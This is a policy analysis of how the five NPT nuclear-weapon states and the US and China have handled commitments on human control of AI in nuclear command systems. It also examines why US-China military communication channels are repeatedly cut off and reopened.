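Much of this work follows the calendar of the NPT, whose members normally hold a review conference every five years. Under Article VI, the five must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and other members use the conferences to ask what they have done. The five prepare by coordinating their positions and agreeing on what to submit, including national reports in a common format. The conference gives them a deadline but also encourages them to spend their time defending their record. Arms Control Today's *The Potential of the P5 Process* reports that some countries without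 nuclear weapons called the group a "cartel" that was protecting its monopoly, although most welcomed the talks.

The published statements name no military officers, and the heads of delegation named in the 2019 and 2021 statements were all diplomats. Officers may attend as advisers, especially when experts discuss doctrine. In 2012 the delegates toured the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and saw how its staff handle missile notifications.

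### Two statements in 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five countries issued a joint statement affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and that none of theirs were aimed at any state. A review conference had been due to open on 4 January, but the pandemic forced another postponement.

The statement does not mention AI or any other new technology. In its most relevant sentence, each country promises to maintain and strengthen its own measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by faulty warning software could count as unintended use, so a diplomat could cite this sentence when asking another government how it checks such software. But the leaders did not promise to describe their measures to each other.

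Later that year France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a more specific pledge without China and Russia. They repeated it at the UN in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), promising to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The pledge therefore covers early warning and intelligence, which inform a decision, and the transmission of a launch order, which executes it. The sentence Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in Lima covers only the decision itself.

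The word "critical" leaves each government some room to interpret it. For example, software might discard sensor readings it classifies as noise and pass the rest to an analyst. A government could treat this filtering as routine and leave it to the machine, although a mistake there would affect everything the analyst sees. The three governments have not published a list of the actions they consider critical.

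Neither China nor Russia joined this pledge after the State Department's public invitation to them in May 2024. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* presented the invitation as a warning to both countries, and their officials may have understood it that way. China later accepted only the narrower Lima wording, and Russia has accepted neither text.

### Meetings under Russian, Chinese and British coordinators

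Russia convened working-level meetings in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July. Its press releases give the dates and places but not the subjects. The meetings are notable mainly because they took place during the war in Ukraine.

China took over as coordinator and hosted an expert meeting in Dubai on 4 December 2024. According to the Chinese press release, the five candidly discussed nuclear doctrines and agreed that the discussion was timely. Xi had accepted the Lima sentence 18 days earlier, so China was well placed to suggest that all five adopt it. The press release does not mention human control or AI. An American contribution to the European Leadership Network series criticises both China and the next coordinator, the United Kingdom, for lacking ambition. It adds that China treats attending P5 meetings as an adequate substitute for direct security talks with the United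 States.

The United Kingdom became coordinator in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year. Its national report to the 2026 review conference lists the main subjects as doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce risk. AI could fit under any of these, but the report does not record anyone raising it.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue among private experts from the five countries since 2021. The experts held a session on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in December 2023 and found it useful enough to hold an online meeting on the subject in June 2024, according to the centre's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). In February 2025, the organisers published a summary of a further meeting, the centre's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface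 Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025).

### The General Assembly vote of 2025

Countries without nuclear weapons raised the subject of AI in nuclear command systems at the UN instead. In July 2025 Mexico began consultations on a General Assembly resolution about it. Its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft would not create any new mechanism or process or affect the UN budget, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

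The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments how they put those policies into practice. The resolution is not legally binding.

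The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

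Speaking for the three Western powers, France explained their vote by saying that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and restated their pledge on human control. That objection is a weak reason to reject a text so close to the pledge. The resolution does mention one benefit, the use of AI to help verify disarmament, and it cites the pledge with approval, though it credits only France and the United Kingdom. The three governments may have objected more to the request that they publish policies and explain how they carry them out. Their votes are poor evidence that they plan to let software make launch decisions.

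Chinese and Russian delegates also explained their votes. Neither government had previously accepted such broad wording. China's abstention is consistent with the narrower Lima sentence, and Russia's objection became clearer at the review conference the next spring.

The five also disagreed about whether to keep talking. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the countries that requested votes on the resolution or parts of it. Seven countries voted against a paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses, such as malfunctions and misleading outputs. Eight voted against putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Supporters won both votes easily, and RSIS considers the continuing discussion the resolution's main value. The Observer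 Research Foundation is more doubtful in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, because the nuclear-armed countries have made such uneven commitments.

A second resolution, on military AI in general, divided the five differently. Russia and the United States voted against it, while China, France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that its delegation now feared "a global governance regime" that would bring AI under centralised control. The resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind, which the United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026).

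### The 2026 review conference

NPT members met in New York in April and May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes how proposals to say that humans must retain control over NC3 initially had unusually broad support. Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, backed versions of this wording. Cambodia stressed that nobody may delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the final draft of 22 May left it out.

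Russia's position has some logic, because a new sentence adds little if commanders already control nuclear weapons and nobody intends to change that. But a government that believes this would also give up little by accepting the sentence. The resolution of the previous December had asked for more than a sentence, and Russia might have worried that other countries would next ask it to show how humans keep control.

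Sethi and Samudra interpret the deletion more broadly, believing that the nuclear-armed states want to leave human responsibility for nuclear use unsettled as a bargaining chip for future negotiations. The evidence for a shared strategy is weak. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts, and three of the other four had already made a similar promise. Those three may have welcomed Russia's objection, since they had voted against Mexico's resolution, but this is a guess.

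The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, so the wording on AI would have had no formal effect even if it had stayed in the draft. The main dispute was over a paragraph on Iran. According to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language faulting Iran and Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision.

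The five were more united in resisting pressure to disarm. Arms Control Today's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* says they methodically forced out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". Delegates also changed a warning about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons to one about "nuclear war". Sethi and Samudra object that this could make limited nuclear use seem acceptable. The change also matters for AI, because a false alarm might lead to the launch of a single missile, which would be a catastrophe even if no war followed.

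### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met for more than an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) called it the first meeting of its kind. Their declaration has four points. The first three concern UN reform, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

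Croucher traces the first half of that point to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed on it in the same week 41 years earlier. The three leaders left out parts of the January 2022 statement that would have been more useful for discussing AI, including the promise to strengthen measures against unintended use.

The promised dialogue could be more important. Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that China has long argued its arsenal is too small to join formal nuclear talks with the other two, so Xi's agreement to any three-way dialogue is a change. "Nuclear risks" is also broad enough to include AI in warning systems. But the leaders did not say who would attend, at what level, where or when, so by early December there was no deadline to judge them by. Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals, and Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wanted "action on disarmament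 diplomacy" to follow.

The omission of AI from the declaration is more telling than in most such texts, because the leaders were thinking about the subject. Xi told Trump at their separate meeting that day that AI should always remain under human control. The three leaders could have copied the Lima sentence into their fourth point, and Russia would then have accepted it for the first time. It may be that Putin refused, as his diplomats had in New York, or that nobody suggested it.

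The table compares what the five have accepted so far.

| Text | Which of the five support it | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, January 2022 | All five | Not specified; each country strengthens its own safeguards against unintended use |
| Three-state pledge, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
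| Lima statement, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | None; four voted against and China abstained | The whole command, control and communications system |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | Not specified |

Using a warning program that reports attacks without a human check would probably break the three-state pledge and would certainly conflict with the UN resolution, but it would be compatible with both texts Russia has signed.

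### Is the P5 process a good place to discuss AI?

The process has the advantage of already including Russia, which takes no part in the US–China talks on AI. Questions about warning and launch procedures would fit into its regular exchange on nuclear doctrine. Attending also carries little political risk, because the meetings are quiet and often held in third countries, and a government can present them as part of its duties under the NPT. The forum would also suit Sun Chenghao's plan to take the US–Chinese consensus on human control to the other three nuclear-weapon states.

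The need for consensus is the greatest obstacle. The five can issue a joint text only if all of them accept it, and Russia is the most reluctant on AI. The three Western powers would also have to decide whether to settle for the Lima wording, which is weaker than their own. If they did, other governments might reasonably ask whether they still stood by the stronger version.

Deeper discussion would also require different participants, because a diplomat can read out a policy on human control but may not know how long an officer has to check an alert, or whether two warning programs share the same data. The European Leadership Network's British contributor doubts that the five states can agree on strategic risk in any case, because they see the threats so differently and their delegates are authorised only to describe national positions.

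India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but take no part in the P5 talks. They own only a small share of the world's warheads, but the danger from a false alarm does not depend much on the size of an arsenal. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their leaders would have even less time to question a warning than American or Russian leaders. A P5 agreement would not automatically influence these four states. Pakistan's delegate told the UN disarmament committee in 2025 that the NPT was unequal and discriminatory, and that Pakistan did not consider itself bound by the conclusions of the treaty's review conferences.

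Defenders of the process say that critics expect too much of it. *The Potential of the P5 Process* says it aims to help the five understand each other's doctrines, reassure other NPT members and prepare for later negotiations. By that standard, a meeting can be worthwhile even if it produces no new rule. The five kept meeting while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and rejecting bilateral arms control talks, so the forum gave American and Russian officials a place to discuss doctrine when they had few others. The British contributor reports that Russia and China have resisted new measures to reduce risk but have recently been willing to discuss specific tools.

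This defence is fairly convincing for a first conversation about AI, which would not need a joint text. At a doctrine meeting, each delegation could explain where its procedures require a person's approval. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could start from their pledge, and China from the Lima sentence. Russian diplomats could explain in private why they think such language is unnecessary, and the others could ask what safeguards Russia relies on instead. The coordinator would need to ask each of the five governments to send someone who understands the warning systems. If the first session went well, the coordinator could invite India and Pakistan to a separate one.

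## How channels are cut off and reopened

The P5 process kept going while Russia fought in Ukraine, but contact between the American and Chinese militaries has been much less steady. Since 1989 one government or the other has cut off a large part of it at least seven times. Most of the breaks ended within two years. Every break since 2008 has been over Taiwan, whatever subject the officers were discussing.

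### Seven breaks

*U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), written for the US Congress, records the earlier breaks. The table adds the later ones and counts a break as over when regular talks restarted. The consultative talks in the table were annual meetings between senior defence officials from the two countries that began in 1997.

| Start | Trigger | Who cut what | Length | How contact resumed |
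|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Chinese troops killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square | United States: military contacts and arms sales | Just over four years | Bill Clinton re-engaged China's leaders in autumn 1993 |
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | China: military contacts | About 8 months | Consultative talks in January 2000 |
| April 2001 | An American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan | United States: ship and aircraft visits; other meetings case by case | About 20 months | Jiang Zemin visited George W. Bush in Texas in October 2002; consultative talks followed in December |
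| October 2008 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China: senior visits and other exchanges | About 5 months | Policy talks in February 2009 |
| January 2010 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China: some exchanges, including a visit by Defense Secretary Robert Gates | About 10 months | Consultative talks in December 2010; Gates visited in January 2011 |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China: theatre commanders' talks, policy talks and maritime safety talks | 15 months | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside to restart all three |
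| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China: arms control talks between diplomats | Neither side appears to have announced a restart | |

The United States only partly cut off military contacts with China in 2001. A Pentagon memo of 30 April outlined a full suspension, but the White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved contacts one by one. Chinese officers wanted to restore the relationship and spent years seeking a visit from Rumsfeld, who came in October 2005.

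China's 2022 break was the most explicit. On 5 August, two days after Pelosi left Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed three military channels it was "canceling" and five areas of civilian cooperation it was "suspending", including climate talks and work against illegal drugs, in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). All three canceled channels eventually resumed.

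By the time Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, the Chinese military had reduced contact to "perfunctory levels", according to an introduction to Finkelstein (2023), and restoring it was high on the American agenda. The presidents agreed to resume senior military communication and the three channels China had cancelled. The policy talks resumed after eight weeks, the maritime talks after nearly five months, and the talks between theatre commanders, who could do the most in an emergency, after ten months.

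The Woodside summit did not prevent another break in dialogue. American and Chinese diplomats had held a round of arms control talks in Washington nine days before the summit. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry halted those talks before a second round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later China's defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, as Robertson reported.

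### What survived

No kind of channel has survived every break, though the maritime safety talks came closest until 2022. Officers held a special maritime meeting in Guam in September 2001, five months after the collision, and another in Honolulu in October 2010, while the consultative talks were still suspended. The Honolulu meeting achieved little. Kan reports that the Chinese delegation refused to accept that accidents could happen and said the Americans would be to blame for any collision because they were operating there.

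Some contacts survived because they were part of a larger event. In May 2010 the Pentagon's top official for Asia and the head of US forces in the Pacific travelled to Beijing for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting led by American diplomats and finance officials. In November 2022, three months after China cancelled the military talks, Austin met his Chinese counterpart at a regional conference in Cambodia. At such a conference, a Chinese minister can meet an American without seeming to reward Washington.

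Fighting piracy, which served both China and the United States, also helped reopen channels. In December 2010 the commander of a Chinese anti-piracy force visited the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.

In 2024 the defence channels fared better than the diplomatic one. Two months after China halted the arms control talks, it hosted the annual defence policy talks in Beijing, and the theatre commanders held their first call. China evidently halted the arms control talks because doing so would send a message without undoing everything the presidents had agreed on at Woodside.

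China may again have been selective about which military contacts it allowed after the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025. Maritime officers from both countries still met in May 2026, but in August Politico reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had spent months trying to get an invitation to China without success. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026), who doubted Politico's report, wrote that Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, blamed the arms package. Politico also reported that no recent holder of Colby's post had visited Beijing alone and that China had no equivalent official to host him. Global Times added that Pete Hegseth seemed sceptical about the trip. Given these other possible reasons, the lack of an invitation is weak evidence that China was retaliating for the arms package.

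The channels that survived tended to be less visible or to give China something it wanted, but they were not necessarily useful in a crisis. For example, the defence telephone link stayed in place throughout the 2022–23 break, but China refused Austin's call in February 2023.

### Why China withholds contact

Chinese officials have openly described suspension as a penalty. In August 2022 the defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian called the cancellations a "necessary warning" to the United States and Taiwan, China Daily reported. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Talking While Gray Zone Fighting* (2023) describes military exchanges as a symbolic "reward-punishment mechanism" for the Communist Party. After imposing the penalty, China can benefit again by offering to resume talks at a time that suits it. Chinese officers declined to host Gates in June 2010, then in October invited him to visit the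 following January, the month of President Hu Jintao's trip to Washington.

Another explanation is the "seat-belt" argument that safety measures encourage American patrols near China. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say that Chinese leaders also think codes of conduct legitimise operations they want to stop. They add that Chinese strategists see crises partly as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick call could spoil those chances. Similarly, the former US official Kurt Campbell said in 2014 that Chinese forces deter by leaving others uncertain, rather than by displaying strength as American forces do, so familiarity weakens China's deterrent.

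If talks encouraged patrols, a long break should have made American commanders more cautious, but there is no public sign that it did. American aircraft were still flying near China in October 2023, when the Pentagon official Ely Ratner complained, in remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing, that Chinese officers refused to open lines of communication while their pilots made dangerous intercepts. Testing the theory properly would require flight records, and Chinese leaders may believe it even if it is wrong.

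The two sides also disagree about whether contact or strategic agreement should come first. A 1999 study by the research organisation CNA, which Kan summarises, found that American officers start with working-level contact and hope to build towards strategic agreement, while Chinese officers expect the agreement to make contact possible. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said in 2011 that Western militaries consider transparency necessary for trust, while China's military wants trust to come first. An officer who believes this would see little sense in continuing safety talks after a large arms sale to Taiwan.

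Americans generally see the talks as guardrails that both countries need. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) argues that crisis mechanisms cannot make officials show restraint, but they lower the odds of a conflict that neither government wants. Some Chinese experts agree. China Leadership Monitor reports that some Chinese military and civilian scholars recommend direct communication in a crisis. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* cites similar advice from the Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng, though CSIS doubts that it reflects government practice.

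Events in 2020 are the best evidence that China's reluctance to talk depends on circumstances. During the last six months of Donald Trump's first term, Chinese officials repeatedly contacted the Americans because they feared he would start a war over Taiwan to win re-election, according to Foreign Affairs (2023). Crisis Group describes a fear of attacks on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. In both accounts, the Chinese government wanted to talk because it thought it might be attacked. General Mark Milley used the defence telephone link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, and this time the Chinese side took the call.

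### Limits set in Washington

American politics has also restricted contact. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry and a Chinese general set up a joint commission to help convert military factories to civilian work and to exchange technology. Members of Congress feared that the commission was helping companies tied to the Chinese military and restricted its funding. Perry closed it in July 1996 because of these objections to its work.

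Congress went further in October 1999 with its law against contacts that create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure". The law lists 12 areas, and five are especially relevant to AI:

- nuclear operations
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
- "other advanced capabilities" of the armed forces
- military-related technology transfers, which the law lists together with arms sales.

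The law exempts only search and rescue and humanitarian work. It does not prohibit discussion of the subjects it covers, and it does not define "inappropriate". In 2001 two members of Congress accused the Clinton administration of violating the law by letting Chinese officers visit a US command the year before. An official planning talks on AI would have to expect similar accusations.

Chinese officers call the law an "obstacle" to better relations. It has been in force both when relations were good and when they were bad, so it cannot explain when the breaks happened. It also had little effect on ordinary exchanges, at least in Gates's time. Admiral Robert Willard told Congress in 2010 that he agreed with Gates that no exchange had come close to the legal limit.

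Contact can also lapse without anyone announcing a break. Rumsfeld had begun reviewing all exchanges with China before the 2001 collision, because a new administration wanted to know what they achieved. Haenle (2021) reported in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* that the two countries had gone more than three years without formal high-level strategic dialogues. According to Crisis Group, the heads of the two defence ministries had no contact from August 2020 to April 2022. That 20-month gap spanned a change of US president and was longer than the break over Pelosi's visit. The dialogue between the two joint staffs, agreed in 2017, was also "subsequently disbanded", according to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*.

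### A small model of the decision

A simple calculation shows how these motives could lead a government to cut a channel that it considers useful. All the numbers are invented. The channel's expected benefit in a year is

chance of a crisis × drop in the chance of escalation × damage from escalation.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 2 per cent chance of a serious crisis in the coming year. They also think the channel would lower the chance of that crisis escalating from 20 to 15 per cent, and that escalation would do 10,000 units of damage. The channel is worth 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000, or 10 units, to them over the year. If cutting it for that year sends a signal worth 25 units, perhaps by making Washington hesitate over the next arms sale, they will cut it.

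| Situation (invented numbers) | Benefit of keeping the channel | Value of the signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 10 | 25 | Cut |
| Leaders fear an attack and put the chance of a crisis at 20 per cent | 100 | 25 | Keep |
| Officers also use the channel every week for work worth 20 units a year | 30 | 25 | Keep |
| Few people know that the channel exists | 10 | 4 | Keep |
| Leaders believe the channel encourages American patrols that cost them 8 units | 2 | 25 | Cut |

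The second row resembles 2020, when Chinese officials sought contact. The first row shows why a government risks little by cutting a channel that officers rarely use. In 98 years out of 100 there is no crisis, and nobody misses the channel. Even a 15-month break carries only about a 2.5 per cent chance of a crisis, while the government sends its signal at once.

A channel can also lose value because it has failed before. If officials remember unanswered calls and expect the channel to lower the chance of escalation by one percentage point instead of five, its expected yearly benefit falls from 10 units to 2. The channel is then easier to cut, and each new break gives officials another reason to expect little from it.

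An American might object that 10,000 units is far too low a figure for the damage from a possible nuclear war. If the damage were a million units, the channel in the first row would be worth 1,000 a year, and cutting it for a signal worth 25 would be reckless. Leaders would do it only if they thought the channel lowered the chance of escalation by less than about an eighth of a percentage point. On this reading, the two governments disagree mainly about whether the channel works. Reminding Chinese officials how terrible a war would be is therefore unlikely to change their minds, but an example of a call that prevented a clash might.

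Kan describes a long-running argument in Washington that American officials give China leverage by showing how much they value military talks. One option Kan lists is to make fewer eager requests. That would make China's suspension of talks less effective as a penalty, but it could also keep a channel closed for longer, since China would gain less by reopening it.

In the model, each government is a single actor that carefully weighs its options. Real leaders may cut off a channel out of anger, or because no official wants to defend talking to Americans at the time.

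### Do the proposed remedies work?

Holding talks at a lower rank helped in 2024 and 2026, when working-level meetings continued while China reportedly turned away more senior Americans. It did not help in 2022, when China cancelled the policy talks and maritime talks even though both were already below ministerial level. Freeman and McFarland suggest quiet meetings between designated officials, citing the regular talks that the American and Chinese governments kept up from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit to China in 1971, even though neither recognised the other. Those talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but diplomats conducted them, and they showed little goodwill that either government could withdraw in protest.

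Limiting talks to technical subjects protects them from political disputes less than supporters hope. China-US Focus observes that the existing mechanisms are mostly tactical and technical, yet still "subject to the political atmosphere". For example, China cancelled the maritime talks even though they dealt with preventing collisions, a highly technical subject.

Fixed calendars have a similar record. The consultative talks took place every year from 1997 to 2014 except 1999, 2001, 2003 and 2008. A break began in three of those four years. A fixed calendar helps after a dispute because officials know which meeting comes next, but it also gives an angry government an obvious meeting to cancel.

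Backing from the two presidents is the best way to reopen a channel, as Woodside showed, but it is much less reliable for keeping one open. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in 2009 to improve military relations, and China suspended exchanges the following January. China also threatened to cancel the September 2026 summit, telling Washington that it would call off Xi's visit if the United States approved new arms sales to Taiwan first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales to Taiwan* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Xi was in Washington, saying that "our two militaries should maintain regular dialogue", as The News International's *Xi urges US-China military dialogue and warns against confrontation* (2026) reported. Xinhua reported in November that Chinese spokesmen still present military talks as a way to carry out what the presidents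 agreed. A quarrel between the presidents would therefore remove the stated reason for holding the talks.

A written link would change the calculation more than any of these. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-only hotline that would let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese officer could confirm receipt without negotiating with a foreigner, and there would be no meeting to cancel. China has not tried such a link with the United States. The written link between the American and Russian risk reduction centres outlasted their governments' strategic talks, but both sides had used it routinely for decades.

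Unofficial talks can partly fill the gap when official channels are cut off. Freeman and McFarland credit private experts with telling the Pentagon about Chinese fears in 2020. But such talks are vulnerable to a loss of funding. The US Institute of Peace, a congressionally funded body where Freeman and McFarland had both worked, has since closed.

### Would AI be safer outside a military channel?

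If AI had been on the agenda of the policy talks in 2022, the two militaries would have stopped discussing it there for 15 months because of a politician's visit to Taiwan. The arms control talks would have been no safer, since they lasted for one round.

A civilian channel would not necessarily have done better, since five of the eight items on China's 2022 list were civilian. China also suspended talks on climate change, a shared danger that neither country blamed on an attack by the other. Officials now describe AI accidents in much the same way. The economic channel that now handles AI depends on the presidents, so it is vulnerable to disputes over Taiwan as well as trade. AI safety was among the expected subjects of the September summit that China threatened to cancel, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Sputnik.

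The next dispute over Taiwan will probably be about a further $14 billion arms package, which Trump has put on hold and called a bargaining chip. Wu (2026) reported in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* that Taiwan was still discussing individual purchases with Washington and had received no notice of a change in policy. If Trump approves the package, China will have several meetings it could cancel to show displeasure, including any that deal with AI.

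A second channel would reduce the risk only if the two did not always close together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a military and an economic channel are each closed a fifth of the time. Both would be shut 4 per cent of the time if unrelated disputes closed them, but 20 per cent if the same dispute always closed both, in which case the second channel would add no protection. The 2022 list stopped military and civilian contacts on the same day, which suggests that the real figure would be well above 4 per cent.

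An AI accident could also cause a break in contact. In 1999 and again in 2001, one government cut military contact after a deadly accident, when the two sides most needed to explain themselves. If an American drone killed Chinese sailors because of a software fault, Chinese leaders might refuse the meeting where American officers could describe the fault. Moving AI to a civilian channel would not solve this, because public anger would be just as great. The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance that written warnings between duty officers will continue during a suspension.
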